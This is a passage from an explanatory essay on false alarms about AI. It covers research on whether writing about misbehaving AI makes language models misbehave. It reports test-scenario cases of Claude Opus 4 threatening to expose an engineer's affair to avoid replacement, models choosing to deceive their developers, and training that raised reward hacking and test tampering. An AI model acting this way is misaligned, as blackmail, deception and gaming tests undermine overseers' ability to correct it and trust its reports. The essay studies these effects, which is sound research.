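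Delaying GPT-2 for nine months did little harm, but false alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent tornado warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase (a measure of typical variation) in the share of false warnings was associated with 12–29% more deaths. If the same is true of AI, warnings about weak models could lead people to ignore a justified warning about a dangerous one.

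Researchers disagree about how often warnings about new technologies prove false. In a review that the European Environment Agency relies on, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and confirmed only four. They counted a case only if a government had regulated something as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary. The four were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of maize. They sorted the rest into groups that included real risks, unresolved risks, and alarms that never led to regulation.

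These criteria favour precaution because they can leave out false alarms. A scare that frightens the public and ruins an industry does not count unless a government also regulates. GPT-2 could not have qualified, because a company, not a government, delayed its release. Unresolved cases do not count either, and proving that something is harmless is much harder than proving that it is dangerous, so false alarms may stay unresolved for decades. Suppose that 44 of the 88 risks were real and 40 were unresolved or never regulated. The other four would be false alarms and would make up 8% of the 48 settled cases, nearly twice their share of the full list.

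The choice of cases could bias the result in either direction. Critics of precaution presumably listed the examples they found most convincing, so warnings that nobody bothered to criticise might include even fewer false alarms. But a critic who works from famous regulatory disputes will miss many minor scares that people forgot because nothing came of them. The review is good evidence that critics called many warnings false too readily. To measure how often warnings are false, researchers would need to list every warning made in some field and period before anyone knew how it turned out.

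### Can writing about dangerous AI make it dangerous?

Merton also described the opposite of a self-defeating prediction, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) he imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank does fail, because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

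Fear of AI could work similarly among people, for example if each company hurries to build a dangerous system because it expects a less careful rival to build one first. Researchers have tested a more direct way that expecting a harm could cause it. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including novels and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. When a developer then trains such a model to act as an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AI systems in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

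Anthropic believes it has seen an example. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it, for instance by saying it would reveal an affair unless they left it running. Anthropic said the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

The research behind this claim supports a weaker one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained experimental models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI. Blackmail in the tests fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had some other name, which is consistent with it falling back on patterns learned from text about AI in general. But they added good stories without removing bad ones, so the drop in blackmail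 does not show what caused the blackmail in the first place. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the behavior to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hardly covered situations in which Claude could act on its own.

A better test is to remove the text, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. The first model learned from ordinary text, and the second from ordinary text with almost everything about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked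 it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

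The result for the filtered text is the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. Adding more stories of misbehaviour had much less effect, raising misaligned choices by six points in the scenarios those stories covered and not at all in the others. Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect.

There are several reasons for caution. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text did only a little better. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because training is expensive, so some of the differences could be due to chance. After further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, the model with extra stories of misbehaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But adding such stories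 only near the end of the first stage of training did lead to a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

The effect was weaker in a larger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, and trained copies on either the good or the bad documents from that study. They then trained these copies, and one that had seen neither set, to reason through problems in mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like those above, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents showed no consistent difference, and both behaved at least as well as the copy that had seen neither set. All three had similar average scores on tasks where they acted as agents. OpenAI suggests that any discussion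 of misbehaviour, whether in good or bad documents, may make it easier for later training to discourage misbehaviour.

In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents stating that Claude often games its tasks to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they report that training on these documents raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses in one model and from 4.1% to 7.2% in another, but not in every model they tried. Realistic safety training afterwards removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as deception and tampering with tests, but left slight increases in milder ones. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and note that they used far more text about reward hacking than a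 model's training data would normally contain.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily later training can override such documents. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to choose ships for a fictional trading company. Some models first learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of principles, and then from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one such model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

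Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can make models better, and they doubt that anyone can rely on this. If a few examples can undo the effect of a large body of writing about good motives, a few may also undo any harm done by gloomy novels. So what developers reward late in training is likely to matter more than what the public writes about AI.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, argues from the experiment on reward hacking that publishing detailed accounts of how AI might cause harm could make AI systems more likely to cause it. The evidence so far does not justify much secrecy. The effect is small or absent in the larger model that OpenAI tested, and developers can filter their training text or add better examples. Secrecy would also make dangers harder to recognise for people who have never read about them. Developers may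 even be able to use such text. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained models on descriptions of unsafe AI labelled with a special marker, and the models behaved better when the marker was absent. The benefit shrank once the amount of this text passed a certain point.

### When a warning has not come true

If no one has observed a predicted harm, people may have prevented it, it may come later than predicted, it may have happened unnoticed, or the prediction may have been wrong.

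| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Similar people or systems without the precaution suffered more | Unprotected groups had the same chances and came to no harm |
| Late | The conditions for the harm are still developing, or it has a long latency | The conditions have been in place for longer than the harm needs |
| Unseen | A search of old records finds cases, or staged tests go unnoticed | A thorough search with a known success rate finds nothing |
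| Mistaken | Direct tests show that the predicted mechanism does not work | The mechanism works in tests, or near misses keep happening |

Seeing no harm after a warning is evidence that the warning was mistaken, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of harm. Suppose there are 100 warnings about harms that are easy to miss and have no deadline, and 40 of the warnings are mistaken. Of the other 60 harms, 20 are prevented, 15 have yet to happen, 10 happen unnoticed, and 15 happen in plain sight. Someone who hears one of these warnings and then sees no harm can rule out only the 15 that happen in plain sight, so the chance that the warning was mistaken rises from 40% to 40/85, or 47%.

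Suppose instead that each harm has a fixed date and nobody could miss it, as with a national power failure at midnight on 1 January 2000. The 25 harms that would have been late or unseen would then happen on time and be noticed. If nothing happens, the chance that the prediction was mistaken therefore rises to 40/60, or 67%. Prevention is still a serious possibility, and only a comparison with those who took no precautions can make it much less likely.

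More than one explanation can be true of the same warning. With the Y2K bug, repairs prevented some failures, others went unnoticed for a while, and the most extreme forecasts were probably wrong. With deepfakes in 2024, researchers searched hard and found few, so they are unlikely to have missed a large number, but they could not rule out a small effect or a later one.

For AI-assisted biological attacks, most of the evidence that would distinguish between the explanations is missing. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested only novices and models from mid-2025. Developers know how many dangerous requests their safeguards have blocked, but not how many of the people who made them would have attempted an attack. An attempt that failed in someone's home might also have gone unnoticed. Better evidence would come from repeating the trial with current models and experienced biologists, and from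 police records of whether people caught preparing an attack had tried to use AI and what had stopped them.
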